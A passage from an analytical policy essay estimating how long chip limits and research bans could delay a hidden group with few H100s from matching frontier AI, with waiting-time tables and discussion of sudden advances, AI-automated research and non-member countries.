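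Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the 36 methods, so Barnett concluded that limits on chips alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much. But the requirements are growing. Among methods that needed a significant amount of computation, total computation rose about 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed about 2.1-fold, while the computing power that a dollar buys rose only 1.3-fold. If those trends continue, the typical new method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations.

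These figures record what researchers used, and a well-equipped laboratory has little reason to economize. A group with few chips could stop weak experiments sooner and try smaller models. On the other hand, Barnett left out failed experiments and counted only the paper that introduced each method, missing most of the later work that showed the method still helped in large models. The catalogue also covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

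Gundlach and colleagues give a stronger reason to think that a small group would struggle. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. If that trend holds for larger runs, the advantage would be about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and several hundred-fold at the scale of 2023.

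Developers made another such gain when they learned to divide computation better between enlarging a model and training it on more text. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct for 2012 to 2023. That improvement was 3,360-fold in total, or about 2.1-fold a year. For tiny runs of 10¹⁶ operations, it may have been only about 20-fold over the whole period.

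Methods that save a larger share of computation at larger scales are also harder to recognize. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one test is enough to measure the saving if it is proportionally the same at every scale, but researchers have to test at many scales if it grows. A group with only a few chips could find a method as important as the transformer and discard it because it looked mediocre in small tests.

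This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, more than ten times the 1.3 × 10²² that Gundlach and colleagues use to represent a leading model of 2023. The group could benefit fully from the transformer, but it would be at a disadvantage with future methods whose benefits appear only in much larger runs. Nobody knows how common such methods will be, and past evidence is limited. Epoch AI points out that the study's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, while its conclusions extend to runs about 100,000 times as large.

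Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme version of this dependence on scale:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is training computation. Better methods raise capability until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until someone adds chips. If capability worked this way, governments could limit it by limiting chips, without restricting research.

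But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the historical pattern may have arisen because researchers had large runs to improve, so they found methods that suited large runs. If they had to work with a few chips for years, they might find methods that suit small runs, as some university laboratories already do. Barnett raises the same possibility. A long ban could therefore lead people who break it to develop the methods that chip inspectors are least able to control.

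### An illustration with 16 chips

The following calculation is an illustration, and every number in it is open to dispute. A hidden group has 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored sites. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the group manages to use 40% of that speed. In a year, it performs

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations

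where 3.15 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year. The group wants to match a frontier model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so its methods must become 2,500 times as efficient. The wait is

ln(2,500) / (s × ln(r)) years

where r is the yearly improvement without a ban and s is the share of that pace that the ban leaves. At threefold a year and full pace, the answer is 7.8/1.1, or about 7.1 years. Chip limits would buy that much time without any restriction on research.

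Scher's guess that 1% to 10% of the effort would survive a research ban can be used to estimate s. If progress is proportional to effort, 10% of the effort gives s = 0.1, and the wait becomes 71 years. But researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing nine-tenths of them might reduce progress by much less than nine-tenths. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that progress is proportional to the square root of effort, which makes s about 0.32 and the wait 22.5 years. With only 1% of the effort left, the wait is about 710 years under the first assumption and 71 years under the second.

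| Yearly improvement without a ban | Full effort | 10% of effort, square root | 10% of effort, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 10.5 years | 33 years | 105 years |
| 3-fold | 7.1 years | 22.5 years | 71 years |
| 6-fold | 4.4 years | 14 years | 44 years |
| 10-fold | 3.4 years | 11 years | 34 years |
| 20-fold | 2.6 years | 8 years | 26 years |

The research ban itself adds only the difference between a wait with reduced effort and the wait with full effort. That difference is about 15 or 64 years at threefold a year, and between 6 and 23 years at 20-fold.

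More chips would shorten the wait. With 1,000 H100s, which intelligence agencies might or might not notice, the group would need a 40-fold gain. At full effort, with methods improving threefold a year, that would take about 3.3 years. At a tenth of the effort, it would take 11 or 33 years. A group could also link many small clusters over the internet. MIRI's summary of its 2026 papers describes a calculation by Robi Rahman in which less than $4 billion of hardware, in clusters too small to require monitoring, could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That leaves a gap of at most fivefold, which would take about 18 months to close at full effort and 5 to 15 years at a tenth of it. A government could spend $4 billion but a rogue academic could not, so the longest waits in the table apply mainly to small groups.

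The table also understates the delay from a ban for other reasons. The last training run would occupy all 16 chips for a year, leaving none for experiments. Scher's guess also covers everyone who would still be working, but people in hiding could not easily share what they found. A group that knew about only a tenth of the remaining work would progress more slowly than the table suggests.

The largest omission is probably that research effort has been growing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it roughly tripled each year while the required computation fell threefold a year. In their model, each improvement can make the next one harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more effort. If progress is proportional to effort, their central estimate implies that constant effort would add the same amount of efficiency each year instead of multiplying it. After ten years at today's level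 of effort, methods would be about 12 times as efficient, compared with 59,000 times if they had kept improving threefold a year. In that case, even a weak ban that only stopped effort from growing could cause a very long delay. But the estimate comes mostly from a period before AI agents did much research, so relying on it would be unwise.

A ban on publication alone would leave companies free to keep working, so total effort might hardly fall. It would still slow outsiders, who could no longer read the results. If ten equally good groups did all the work and nothing leaked, each would see only its own tenth of the results and face the same waits as in the table. In practice, one large company might do far more than a tenth of the work, and its employees would spread results by talking and changing jobs.

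Starting a ban late would greatly reduce the delay it could achieve. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year without restrictions, one year of unrestricted research produces as much progress as ten years under a ban that slows research to a tenth of that pace. Governments could not recover that decade by enforcing the ban more strictly, because the methods would already be public. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, unlike the influence of AI companies or a country's refusal to accept inspectors.

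### One sudden advance

The table assumes steady progress, but progress often comes in jumps. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading companies regularly find changes that save a little computation, sometimes find one that halves it, and once in a while find one that cuts it about tenfold. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, cutting it by a sixth equals two months of ordinary progress, and cutting it tenfold equals about two years.

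Scher and colleagues use the transformer as their example of a jump, citing a 7.2-fold reduction in computation from Ho's 2024 study, or almost two years of progress at once. If the hidden group found something equally good on the first day of the ban, it would then need a 350-fold gain instead of a 2,500-fold one. At the full-effort rate of threefold a year, the wait would fall from 7.1 years to 5.3. At a tenth of the effort, it would fall from 71 years to 53, or from 22.5 to 17 under the square-root assumption.

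The transformer may have been worth much more than that. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage was 77-fold at 2017 scale, and they give Ho's estimate as 60-fold, not 7.2-fold. A 77-fold jump would shorten the waits at a tenth of the effort to 10 and 32 years. Those are still long waits, but a government that had planned for 71 years might have become less vigilant.

The historical average of threefold a year already includes the transformer, so adding a second jump tests what happens if a rare advance comes early. A jump would also give officials less warning. If progress were steady, they could lower the compute threshold each year and look for smaller clusters as the danger grew. After a jump, the clusters they had ignored might already be large enough to be dangerous.

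Such a discovery might leak from the group that made it. If it did, inspectors could still keep the method out of monitored data centers, but a thousand other hidden clusters could use it. Barnett concludes that if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could probably no longer prevent such training by controlling chips.

### If AI systems do the research

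Scher's estimate of the remaining effort covers people, whom a law can deter. AI agents that can find and test methods would replace some of the effort that the ban removed. If the agents made each remaining researcher four times as productive, the remaining effort would count as 40% of the pre-ban level instead of 10%. At threefold a year, the 71-year wait would shrink to 18 years and the 22.5-year wait to 11. A tenfold increase in productivity would cancel the ban's effect and return both waits to 7.1 years.

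Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in an April 2026 survey for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. The hidden group would also have to run its agents on the same 16 chips it needed for experiments, or rent agents from a company that might notice what the agents were doing.

Productivity would rise over time, because better methods produce better models, which can then find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an index that combines many tests. They calculate that this feedback loop would keep speeding up without more people or chips only if each extra point on the index made AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even the engineers' generous estimate of a fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point over that range (1.09¹⁶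 is roughly 4), so the loop was too weak to sustain itself over that period. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to strengthen, and better models have come out since.

If the loop became self-sustaining, the table would be useless, because s would keep rising. In the simplest version of their model, cutting the number of researchers would postpone the acceleration but not prevent it. A shortage of chips might prevent it, since AI agents need computation both to think and to run experiments. As AI systems take over research, chip limits therefore matter more and laws aimed at human researchers matter less.

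A ban would work better if it began before models that can automate research were widely available. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the best open-weight models fill about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. Even if a country deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues say that governments need to stop AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system.

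### Countries outside the agreement

Many critics of an AI halt argue that it would only give the lead to countries that refused to join. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She expected a pause to slow the more cautious developers while others continued. She also expected progress to jump when the pause ended, because companies could then use the chips they had accumulated.

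Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused without making anyone else comply, they think the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore propose bringing nearly every country into the pause and denying chips to those that stay out.

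MIRI replied to the objection in more detail on the website LessWrong. It accepted that a country outside the agreement could improve its methods enough to cancel the members' advantage in chips, but expected this to take many years if the country had little computing power. The country's chips would also break down and become obsolete, and would be hard to replace. The members would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from moving there and threaten to arrest those who did forbidden work abroad.

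In the illustration, the effect depends on how much of the world's research the country does. If it kept a third of the original effort going and published the results, the hidden group in a member state could read them. At threefold a year, the group's wait would be at most about 21 years if progress is proportional to effort, and 12 under the square-root assumption. These waits are substantially shorter than 71 and 22.5 years, but still longer than the 7.1 years from chip limits alone. A small country with few AI researchers would make little difference unless many people moved there.

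Belrose's point about what happens after a pause is strongest against a limit on chips alone, because researchers could keep developing better methods for companies to use as soon as the limit ended. A ban on research would leave companies with fewer new methods to adopt when it ended, although they could still use any chips and data they had stored up.

### How long is long enough?

Supporters of a halt want the delay so that researchers can learn to control advanced AI. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. If methods improve threefold a year without a ban, chip limits alone would hold off the 16-chip group for seven years. If methods improve tenfold a year, chip limits would hold it off for only 3.4 years, and reaching even a decade would also require cutting research effort.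 Barnett writes that some limits on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. He is concerned that better methods would make lawful training runs more capable almost immediately, before the hidden group became a problem.

All these calculations assume that future AI will still need a lot of computation for training. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety, disputes this in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that learns more like the brain does, and thinks a small team could build it with far less computation than today's models use. Scher and colleagues share this worry and admit that their agreement would fail if such an approach succeeded.

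A ban could also make that danger less likely in any given year, though nobody knows how far away the discovery is, so it can't be included in a table of waiting times. If the world had a 5% chance a year of finding such an approach at full effort, it would have a 64% chance of finding it within 20 years. If a ban cut the yearly chance to 0.5%, the 20-year chance would fall to about 10%. The 5% is invented, and a ban would be least able to achieve a nine-tenths cut in work that needs only a few people and ordinary computers.
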